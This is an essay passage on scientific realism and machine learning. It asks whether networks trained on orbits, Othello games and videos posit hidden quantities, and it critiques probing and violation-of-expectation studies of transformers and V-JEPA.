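Ian Hacking's *Experimentation and scientific realism* (2012) argues that experiments provide the strongest evidence for unobservable entities when experimenters use those entities as tools to produce new phenomena and investigate something else, not when they test hypotheses about them. His best-known line about electrons, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, is that "if you can spray them then they are real". He worried that simple cases were not enough, such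 as changing the charge on a metal sphere, which involves only one property of the electron. He was convinced because people often succeed in building new devices that use several well-understood properties of electrons to affect more hypothetical parts of nature.

Reiner and Pierson (1995) object that this argument, like other arguments for realism, depends on inference to the best explanation. It infers that electrons exist because they would explain the device's success. That seems right. When someone holds the second block and the first one changes its rhythm, we still have to infer that a block was there. But even if Hacking hasn't escaped such inferences, the intervention is valuable because it eliminated two accounts that fitted every undisturbed recording. Van Fraassen could accept that too, since the changed rhythm is observable.

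### Mixing up the hidden causes

The same problem arises in statistics, without any physics. Suppose a computer generates pictures of a ball from two hidden numbers, $z_1$ for its size and $z_2$ for its brightness. The two are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A function $g$ turns them into pixels, so a picture is $x = g(z_1, z_2)$. Now define two other numbers:

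$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. The probability density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves distances alone. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. If the function changes to match,

$$\tilde g(u_1,u_2) = g\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

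it produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. Any other angle works as well, so infinitely many pairs of hidden numbers fit the data perfectly. A learner that settled on $u_1$ and $u_2$ would have no variable for size. If someone enlarged the ball by one unit and left its brightness alone, one of the learner's variables would go up by about 0.71 and the other would go down by the same amount.

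Sometimes it is enough to assume that the hidden numbers are not Gaussian. If both are spread evenly over an interval, the possible pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the new coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ are no longer independent, because $u_2$ must be zero when $u_1$ is at its maximum. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, uses this kind of clue, which works when $g$ is linear but not when $g$ can be any smooth function. In that case, one can stretch each evenly spread number into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into evenly spread numbers. The new numbers are also independent, but each mixes size and brightness.

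Another construction shows that, in the nonlinear case, requiring hidden factors to be independent does not single out one set of them. Each person in a large population can be assigned two numbers, the share of people who are shorter and the share of people of exactly the same height who weigh less. These numbers are independent, and together they determine the person's height and weight. By the usual standard they qualify as hidden factors behind the data, but the first is only height on a different scale. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair that qualifies equally well.

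Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied then-popular methods for learning disentangled representations, in which each variable tracks one of the factors that produced the data, such as size or brightness. They showed that learning such a representation without labels is impossible unless both the models and the data have suitable biases.

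They also compared existing methods in a large experiment. The methods produced the properties their training objectives encouraged. But without labels for the true factors, the researchers found no way to tell which trained models had separated the factors well. Better separation also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

That last finding is less secure than the proof. An instrumentalist might welcome it, since it suggests that identifying the right factors brings no practical benefit, but the longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), claims only that better separation doesn't necessarily reduce the number of examples needed. It also reports that the standard measures of disentanglement don't always agree, so part of the problem may be deciding what counts as success.

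### What has to be added

The rotated variables fit single pictures perfectly, but they can fail once the learner has more information. The table gives the covariance between the two hidden variables (a measure of how they vary together) in four situations.

| What the learner has | Size and brightness | The rotated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single pictures | 0 | 0 |
| Video: the first variable now, the second one frame later | 0 | −0.4 |
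| A second setting, in which sizes vary more | 0 | −1.5 |
| Pictures taken while someone holds the size fixed | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, size changes slowly and brightness flickers, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 between one frame and the next. Size then carries no information about the next frame's brightness. Each rotated variable does carry information about the other's next value, since their covariance across frames is $\tfrac12(0.1 - 0.9) = -0.4$. A learner that looks for hidden variables that evolve separately will therefore reject the rotated pair. This works only if the two factors have different correlations. If both were 0.9, the covariance would be zero at every angle of rotation, and the video would help no more than separate pictures.

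The third row uses an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity, such as the time of day or the location, that changes how the hidden factors are distributed but not how they produce pictures. Here the variance of size rises from 1 to 4 in the second setting, while the variance of brightness stays the same. Only the original pair is uncorrelated in both settings. Again the factors must respond differently, because if both variances rose to 4, the rotated pair would also be uncorrelated in both settings. The paired photos in contrastive learning also provide extra information of this general kind, since the pairing shows which two pictures came from one original.

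These calculations rule out rotations, but ruling out every nonlinear rearrangement takes stronger conditions, such as more settings in which the factors vary in more different ways. Even then, the result depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. In the two-block example, a method that looks for separately evolving variables would find the two vibrations instead of the two blocks. The vibrations describe the undisturbed system well, and engineers often prefer them, but touching the second block disturbs both vibrations at once.

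Independence also fails whenever one hidden cause affects another. Suppose larger balls are brighter, so that brightness is $z_2 = z_1 + n$, where $z_1$ is size and $n$ is separate random variation with variance 1. Passive data fit the reverse model equally well, in which brightness determines size through $z_1 = \tfrac12 z_2 + m$, where $m$ has variance $\tfrac12$. Painting the ball to make it brighter distinguishes the two models, because only the second implies that the ball will grow. Pearl makes the same point about the barometer and the storm, but here the learner receives only pixels and has to find the variables as well as the causal arrows between them.

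The bottom row of the table shows how interventions help to find the variables. If someone holds the ball's size fixed, only one of the original variables changes its behaviour, but in the rotated version both change and become perfectly correlated. Researchers in causal representation learning therefore often look for variables where each intervention affects as few as possible. This is still an assumption, because the pictures alone don't rule out that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the real causes and that someone intervened on both in a coordinated way. The person who intervened usually knows whether that happened, but a learner that receives only the pictures has to be told or guess.

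### Whether this counts against networks

These derivations don't depend on the learner being a neural network. The two blocks are as ambiguous for a physicist with one sensor as for a transformer, and the rotation argument applies to any method that works only from the distribution of the data. If non-uniqueness meant that networks can't posit entities, then Le Verrier, who had to guess at Neptune's distance, couldn't have posited Neptune either.

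Learners of every kind break ties between equally predictive hypotheses with an inductive bias, such as the Apperception Engine's preference for short theories or transformers' tendency to represent merged processes separately. Such a bias will lead to one answer, but Locatello and colleagues' theorem implies that whether the answer is right depends on whether the bias happens to fit the world.

Scientists have an advantage over a network that learns from a fixed dataset, because they can collect different data. They don't always need to intervene to do so. In 1846, a new kind of observation confirmed that Neptune existed, although nobody could manipulate the planet. Machines can also collect new data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam stored rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them,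 ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam wasn't a deep network, but the same survey describes Coscientist, which connected language models to laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry experiments. So the restriction to passive data comes from how people usually train and use networks, not from the networks themselves.

Adam also had a list of rival hypotheses, which ordinary training doesn't provide. A physicist who has written down both the unit-mass and quarter-mass theories can see that holding the block would distinguish them. The transformers trained on Mess3 represented several possible hidden states at once, but those were states of one process, and the experiments didn't test whether a network can compare different theories of the process.

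Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that a network's inputs and outputs stand for aspects of the world, but argues that there is no good general reason to think its internal units and weights do. He compares networks to highly idealised models such as lattice gas automata, which physicists used to simulate fluid flow with points on a grid. These models reproduce the large-scale flow well, but anyone who inferred the structure of a real fluid from the grid would be misled. Non-uniqueness supports part of Duede's argument, because good predictions alone can't show that a network's internal parts match the parts of the world. It doesn't rule out better evidence of a match in particular cases.

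If a network has learned only from recordings of the undisturbed system, there may be no fact about whether it has posited the unit-mass block or the quarter-mass one, since the same activations yield both positions. Its behaviour on a new task could provide clearer evidence. If it has something that works like the unit-mass block, it should need few examples to learn what happens when someone holds that block or adds weight to it, because only one part of the system has changed. A network with something closer to the single equation should have to learn each case more or less afresh. Researchers have looked for this kind of difference in transformers trained on planetary orbits.

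## Whether a good predictor reuses hidden quantities in new tasks

Johannes Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be about as well as Newton's laws do, but Newton's forces and masses also apply to tides, falling apples and spacecraft. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained only on orbits learns something like those forces and masses. If it does, it should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on them.

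The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. Every planet followed Newton's law around its star, but the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. The researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units, into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next one. On new solar systems, its predictions reached an $R^2$ above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, the mean squared error was about 0.00004, compared with 0.04 for a rule that repeats the last position.

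### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe uses a network's outputs to measure which function the network tends to pick when several functions fit a few examples. Researchers fine-tune the network (train it further) on many small invented tasks, then compare its answers on inputs whose labels it has not seen.

The simplest case in the paper is a walker on a line of five positions. The network's training data include the walker's steps (left, right or stay) but never its position. Starting from position 1, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. The researchers create 100 probe tasks. For each one, they randomly assign a 0 or a 1 to every position, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and test it by having it label others.

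Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the network's answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB measures whether the network respects state, by giving the same answer to sequences that end in the same place. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes state, by giving different answers often enough to sequences that end in different places. A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect score on R-IB but fails on D-IB. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

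All five kinds of network tested on the line predicted a legal next step every time. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it, while the transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68. Scores were high when the line had two positions and fell as it got longer.

### Force from a few labels

Vafa and colleagues describe an orbit's continuous state with six numbers: the two masses, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Their probe tasks for orbits were linear functions of these numbers. They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model given the six numbers directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

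They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, with labels for 1% of the points, and the predicted arrows were poor. In a larger test they used 10,000 random solar systems and only the strength of the force. A search program then looked for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. The program, which does what is known as symbolic regression, could use the planet's mass $m_1$, the star's mass $m_2$ and the distance $r$. The right answer is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. It found a different formula in each of five samples:

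| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\dfrac{r\,\big[1.45+\sin\big(1/\sin(r-0.24)\big)\big]}{1+m_2\,r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That conclusion goes further than the table supports, because the samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. More likely, the predictions follow no short formula, and the search found a different bad approximation each time.

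The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to an oracle's predictions. The oracle was a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the force at a point from the two labelled points with the most similar true states. It contains no law of gravity, so passing the same test would not have shown that the transformer had posited a force. The transformer's failure is more informative, since it suggests that the transformer does not treat orbits in similar states as similar.

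A smaller experiment gave three 2025 chatbots (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. Most of their force predictions for the other moments were also poor, although Newton's law must have appeared often in their training text.

### What an orbit reveals about mass

Before blaming the transformer for these formulas, one has to check whether the orbits contain the information that the task requires. A planet of mass $m_1$ at position $\mathbf r$ relative to a star of mass $m_2$ obeys

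$$\ddot{\mathbf r} = -\,G(m_1+m_2)\,\frac{\mathbf r}{r^3}, \qquad F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The motion depends on the sum of the masses, while the force depends on their product. In the simulations, stars had between 0.5 and 5 solar masses, and planets between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$. The planet therefore contributes at most 0.2% of the sum and changes the length of its year by at most 0.1%. But the force is 10,000 times stronger on the heaviest planets than on the lightest in the same orbit. The star's wobble would reveal the planet's mass, but in a typical system it is far smaller than one of the 7,000 bins, and Vafa and colleagues treat it as negligible. So neither a network nor a physicist could work out the strength of the force in a new system from such a record.

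The researchers partly allowed for this by labelling two points from every test system. A physicist could multiply a labelled force by $r^2$, get a constant for that system, and use it everywhere else on the orbit. The network would have to store a constant for each of 1,000 systems in its parameters during fine-tuning and retrieve the right one when it was given that orbit again. The oracle had an easier task because its input included the masses. The five formulas are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be.

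Other results in the paper do not have this problem. In the test on our solar system, the researchers divided each planet's forces by the largest force on that planet, so its mass cancels and the answer depends only on distances and directions. In the tasks with linear functions of state, a planet's mass is too small to matter much, unless the researchers rescaled it. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, seen from their common centre of mass. The ratio of the bodies' distances from that centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the sum of their masses, so the record determines both masses. The second transformer did about as badly on the probe as the first. The formula for its forces was $m_1/e^{r}$, which grows with one mass and falls with distance, as Newton's does, but is not Newton's formula.

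### Reading the force without retraining

Fine-tuning changes every parameter of the network, so it might destroy what the researchers hope to find. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this is what happened. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, left its parameters alone, and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They evaluated it on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range:

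| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

For Jupiter, the fully fine-tuned network had a correlation of about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the deeper layers, while mass was as readable as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, since every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had a mass of exactly 1. That seems to describe the task on our solar system, whose only star is the Sun. It would not explain the failure on the 10,000 random systems, whose stars had many different masses.

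Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. The same researchers trained networks on simulated supernovae, but none learned to predict them well. A linear probe for energy found almost no trace of it, with a correlation of about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network something new.

Internò and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their probe recovers the inverse-square law. The best formula that their search found is $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term, and it doesn't contain the planet's mass. In the simplest formula on their list, the force grows with distance.

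The correlation of 0.91 is better evidence, but it addresses a different question. The probe learned from 10,000 orbits, so it shows that the activations contain the quantities needed to calculate force, in a form that a simple readout can use. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network would use those quantities after seeing a few labels. A physicist asked about the force on a planet still knows how far away the planet is. If the network loses track of distance, then perhaps it could not carry that quantity from one task to another. However, the fine-tuning on our solar system ran for 10,000 steps on very few labels, which might damage useful structure in any network. Changing only the last layer gave a better score, which suggests that the fine-tuning method accounts for part of the failure.

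### An ellipse or a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the problem began in the original training. Bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours in space, but an untrained transformer represents them as no more related than any other two tokens. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the bins) recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a deal-breaker, because computing $1/r^2$ requires knowing $r$. That is probably too strong, since a network that predicts positions almost perfectly must have good information about them somewhere, and Internò and colleagues read the force from a layer much deeper than the embeddings.

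Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead of bins in their own transformers. Networks trained this way tend to become less accurate when they predict many steps in a row, because each small error feeds into the next prediction. Adding random noise to the past positions during training mostly fixed this, and the transformers then predicted better with continuous coordinates than with bins.

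They then varied the context, the number of past positions that the transformer can use, and applied linear probes for two sets of quantities. One was the strength and direction of the force. The other described the ellipse: the lengths of its two axes, and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach and gives the eccentricity. The approximate $R^2$ values were:

| Context | Force | Ellipse |
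|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. In a blog post, *kepler newton*, Liu argues that the Keplerian network also has a world model, though a different one. The Keplerian network predicted better, which they attribute to its use of many points, since this reduces the effect of noise in any one of them. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the Keplerian network, and the researchers had to remove most of the record to get the Newtonian one.

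It is less clear that the Newtonian network posits anything. In these simulations the star always sits at the origin and $GM$, the strength of its pull, is always 1. The force per unit of mass is then $-\mathbf r/r^3$, a function of the planet's current position, which is part of the input. Nothing about it is hidden. For small time steps $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{r_t^3}.$$

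Rearranging this gives the force per unit of mass as $(\mathbf r_{t+1} - 2\mathbf r_t + \mathbf r_{t-1})/\Delta t^2$, which is a linear combination of three positions. If the activations contain the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third, a linear probe can find the components of the force, even if the network never computed a force as a separate step. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because it doesn't cover the strength of the force, which Liu and colleagues also probed, and the formula is inaccurate near the closest approach of very elongated orbits, where a planet travels far in one step. But it makes a high $R^2$ for force much less surprising with a context of two.

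If the stars have different masses, as they did in the data of Vafa and colleagues, two positions no longer determine the next one under this formula, because $GM$ is unknown. A third position is enough, since the three together give the recent acceleration, and so $GM$. Limiting a transformer's context to two positions makes force easy to read, but without the third position the model cannot infer the mass of an unseen or unfamiliar star from its planet's motion, however well it is trained.

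The ellipse meets some of the tests for a posited entity better than the force does, because no single position reveals its shape and it stays the same while the planet moves. The Newtonian network might still do better under intervention. If a passing star knocked a planet onto a new orbit, the Keplerian network would be fitting one ellipse to points from two different orbits, while the Newtonian network would need only two positions after the encounter to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would have this kind of advantage in unfamiliar situations. Their evidence for both models is what linear probes can read from the networks.

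### The Othello board

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an eight-by-eight board. A new tile flips any of the opponent's tiles that it traps in a line, so a tile can change colour many times. A network trained on game records receives as input only the list of squares where the players moved. The list never includes the tiles' colours, but the rules and the moves determine them.

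Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Each network's top choice was a legal move more than 99% of the time. They then ran the probe, giving each board a random 0 or 1, and also fine-tuned the networks on more natural tasks, such as predicting which colour has more tiles. For comparison, they trained networks on the same tasks from scratch.

| Network | Respects state | Distinguishes state | Majority colour, from scratch | Majority colour, after Othello training |
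|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

(The RNN is a basic recurrent network, and the two Mambas are newer designs that also keep a running state.)

The researchers then asked what the networks were using instead of the board. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, so they calculated the score for distinguishing state separately for pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others, and the other four networks also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the output often had wrong tiles but still allowed exactly the right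 moves.

Earlier studies had reported that the network's activations encode the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known one, in which Li and colleagues trained probes to recover the board from a transformer's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. Their probes were non-linear, so they may have computed part of the board themselves instead of only reading it from the activations. Nanda and colleagues later classified each tile by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by whether it was black or white. With that change, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes were right more than 99% of the time from the fourth layer on, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the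 network's moves.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how many squares a probe could get right from where players put their tiles, without any knowledge of flips. A linear probe for black and white got 74.5% of squares right, which is worse than that baseline. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 98.6% right, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. So the transformer does keep track of flips, but in terms of "mine" and "theirs", which researchers did not try first.

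These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues if a network represents the whole board but some squares better than others. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found this pattern and traced it to training. They split the training signal that shapes an activation into three parts. The first, direct part comes from predicting the next token. The second comes from later predictions, because attention lets later positions use what the network computed earlier. The third arises because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one point in the game also takes place at others.

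The direct part helped the network represent squares that affect the next legal moves. Its effect on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts still pushed the network to represent them. Accordingly, linear probes read the squares that affect the next legal moves better than the others, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The same account could explain why the transformer trained on Random-Random-XOR kept distinctions that it didn't need for its next prediction.

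The scores reported by Vafa and colleagues, converted back into frequencies, are also consistent with this. After fine-tuning, the transformer gave different answers for about 15% of pairs with the same board, 23% of pairs whose boards differed but allowed the same moves, and 31% of pairs whose boards allowed different moves. These figures would be 0%, 50% and 50% if it had used only the board, and 0%, 0% and 50% if it had used only the legal moves. Its actual behavior was somewhere in between. Freeborn thinks this is typical of deep learning. According to his "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", networks often combine many locally reliable pieces with little to unify them.

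The probe may not measure reuse very well. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it, matching the trained transformer on the first measure and beating it on the second. Openings that lead to the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that is fairly insensitive to order may score well without having learned anything about the game. Vafa and colleagues tried to prevent this by using openings that were all reorderings of one another, but they also included the shorter sequences within those openings, which do not all contain the same moves.

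To support the probe, they report that networks with better scores also do better on the natural tasks. They combine the two scores into a ratio, R-IB divided by (1 − D-IB), and give its correlation with accuracy on three tasks, without signs, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives almost the same values, but negative, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. Much of this negative correlation is due to one untrained RNN, whose ratio is about 23 while all the others are below 5, but even allowing for that outlier, the figures don't support the claim.

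The natural tasks are a more direct test. The majority colour depends on the colours of tiles all over the board, including many that don't affect the next move. Training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on this task from 75% to 96%, although that training included no tile colours. General familiarity with the game records could explain some of the gain, but an improvement of that size is hard to explain unless the network was reusing at least part of the hidden board.

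## What networks trained on images and video infer about things out of sight

The transformer trained on Othello received every move, and together the moves determine the board. Video gives a network less complete information. Once a ball has rolled behind a screen, the frames no longer show it, and it may or may not come out again. A five-month-old infant can't report what it thinks is behind the screen, so psychologists show infants two matched scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measure which one they look at longer. AI researchers have adapted this method, called violation of expectation, to test networks for object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist while out of view.

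### Surprise as prediction error

Researchers can't time a network's gaze, so they measure how badly it predicts. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define the surprise of a clip $V$ at frame $t$ as

$$S_t = \lVert\, p_\phi(f_\theta(V_{t:t+C})) - g_\psi(V_{t:t+C+M}) \,\rVert_1.$$

The encoder $f_\theta$ turns $C$ frames of context into lists of numbers, from which the predictor $p_\phi$ predicts the next $M$ frames. The function $g_\psi$ describes those $M$ frames as they really turned out, and $S_t$ is the size of the difference. Averaging $S_t$ over the clip gives $\bar S(V)$. The network passes a matched pair if

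$$\bar S(V_{\text{impossible}}) > \bar S(V_{\text{possible}}),$$

so guessing would pass half the pairs.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then drops. In the possible clip the ball is there, and in the impossible one it has gone. With four starting frames, the surprise might be:

| Clip | 1 | 2 | 3 (screen drops) | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.5600 |
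| Impossible | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.5675 |

The clips are identical until the screen drops, so the first two values match. By the fourth, the context already shows an empty floor, and the error falls back. The network passes by 0.0075. These numbers are invented, but their size is realistic. In Garrido and colleagues' permanence tests, the average gap within a pair was 0.0078, while the standard deviation of surprise across possible clips was about 0.016. With that much variation, a single clip's average is hard to interpret unless it is compared with that of its matched clip.

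Benchmarks also have to stop a network from passing because it finds one kind of ending harder to predict. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes sets of four clips that prevent this. In one example, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Only the brick can make the ball change course, and the ball cannot roll straight through it, so each ending appears in one possible clip and one impossible clip.

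### Predicting pixels, representations or objects

VideoMAEv2 cuts a video into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 high and two frames deep, and hides many of them. An encoder processes the visible blocks, a decoder predicts the missing pixels, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and real pixels. Every pixel counts towards this error, including unpredictable details such as the exact texture of a moving leaf.

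V-JEPA, from Meta, also fills in hidden parts of a video, but it predicts the numbers that an encoder would compute from those parts. If $V_C$ is the visible part and $\bar V_C$ the rest, training minimises

$$\lVert\, p_\phi(f_\theta(V_C)) - f_{\theta^{\text{EMA}}}(\bar V_C) \,\rVert_1.$$

The second encoder, $f_{\theta^{\text{EMA}}}$, is a slowly updated average of the first. This helps prevent the encoder from producing the same numbers for every video, which would make prediction trivial but useless. The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable, and no part of the design refers to objects.

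PLATO, a DeepMind model, does refer to objects. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues describe it in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), and based it on the idea that infants divide a scene into objects. Masks mark which pixels belong to which object, an encoder gives each object its own code, and a predictor computes each object's next code from the current and earlier codes of all the objects. The tests of persistence used 15-frame clips in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. PLATO showed the expected pattern of surprise on a range of physical concepts, and Piloto and colleagues found that this depended critically on the object codes. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

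Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA, which has no object masks or object codes, picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2 and two chatbots that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every property IntPhys tests. Object codes therefore can't be necessary for passing this kind of test, whatever they contributed to PLATO. This weakens the support that PLATO's results would otherwise give nativists.

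A smaller V-JEPA scored 85.7% on permanence in IntPhys, against 51.4% for untrained networks, but it did not significantly outperform them on collisions in GRASP, or on solidity (the rule that objects can't pass through each other) in GRASP or InfLevel-lab. It detected changes in an object's shape, but did not reliably detect changes in colour. These failures matter because working out what an unseen thing is doing usually depends on how it interacts with visible things.

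The choice of context length also weakens the permanence result. Garrido and colleagues used whichever length gave the best score for each property, and V-JEPA often did best with only two frames of context and fourteen to predict. At the frame rate they used for IntPhys, the prediction extends almost two seconds ahead. If the ball is visible in the two context frames, its features may persist throughout the prediction, and a clip in which the ball vanishes will then differ more from the prediction than a clip in which it doesn't. Garrido and colleagues point out that a model might have more trouble if the ball appeared early in a longer context and then went out of view. A critic can therefore say that the network extends a recent visual pattern and never represents a ball behind a screen.

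### Longer occlusions

IntPhys 2 is a harder test of memory than earlier benchmarks because objects stay hidden for longer. It has 1,416 photorealistic clips of about ten seconds each. In every test, something goes out of view, sometimes because the camera turns away. The table shows the percent accuracy that Bordes and colleagues reported for each system in 2025.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
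|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

(Cosmos, from Nvidia, predicts the next piece of a video in compressed form.)

The networks had some advantages over the people. On the main set, Bordes and colleagues reported each network's best result over many runs, and the video predictors compared clips in pairs, while people judged one clip at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash is several generations old, so its score doesn't show what current chatbots can do.

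IntPhys 2 changed both the length of the occlusions and the look of the scenes, so either could explain the drop. The look of the scenes is probably not the main cause, because V-JEPA scored 52% and V-JEPA 2 scored 54% on the easiest clips, which show colourful shapes in simple surroundings. Those scores are slightly below the ones for the realistic clips. Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory is the cause, since these networks process only short stretches of video.

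Later results for V-JEPA 2 are no better. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, measured scores between 52.8% and 54.0% on IntPhys 2, depending on context length. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, also used IntPhys 2, but trained probes on labelled examples of possible and impossible clips. The probes learn from the labels what to look for, so their scores aren't comparable with scores based only on a network's own prediction error.

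### Looking for the ball in the prediction

Surprise is an indirect measure, because it reduces a whole clip to one number. Xie and Alanwar examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the hidden place itself. They rendered a ball moving along a row, and from a chosen moment they removed the strip ahead of it from the network's input. The predictor then filled in the strip. They compared its prediction $\hat z$ with the encoder's description of two full clips, one in which the ball rolls on and one in which it vanishes:

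$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}.$$

If $e$ is positive, the prediction is closer to the clip with the ball. The table gives the percentage of 60 scenes where $e$ was positive for one of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2. Two rows are for comparison, one for a ball that was never drawn and one for a program that copies the last view of the moving ball.

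| Seconds out of view | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Ball that had stopped | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Moving ball in a closed box | – | – | 5 | 2 | 0 |
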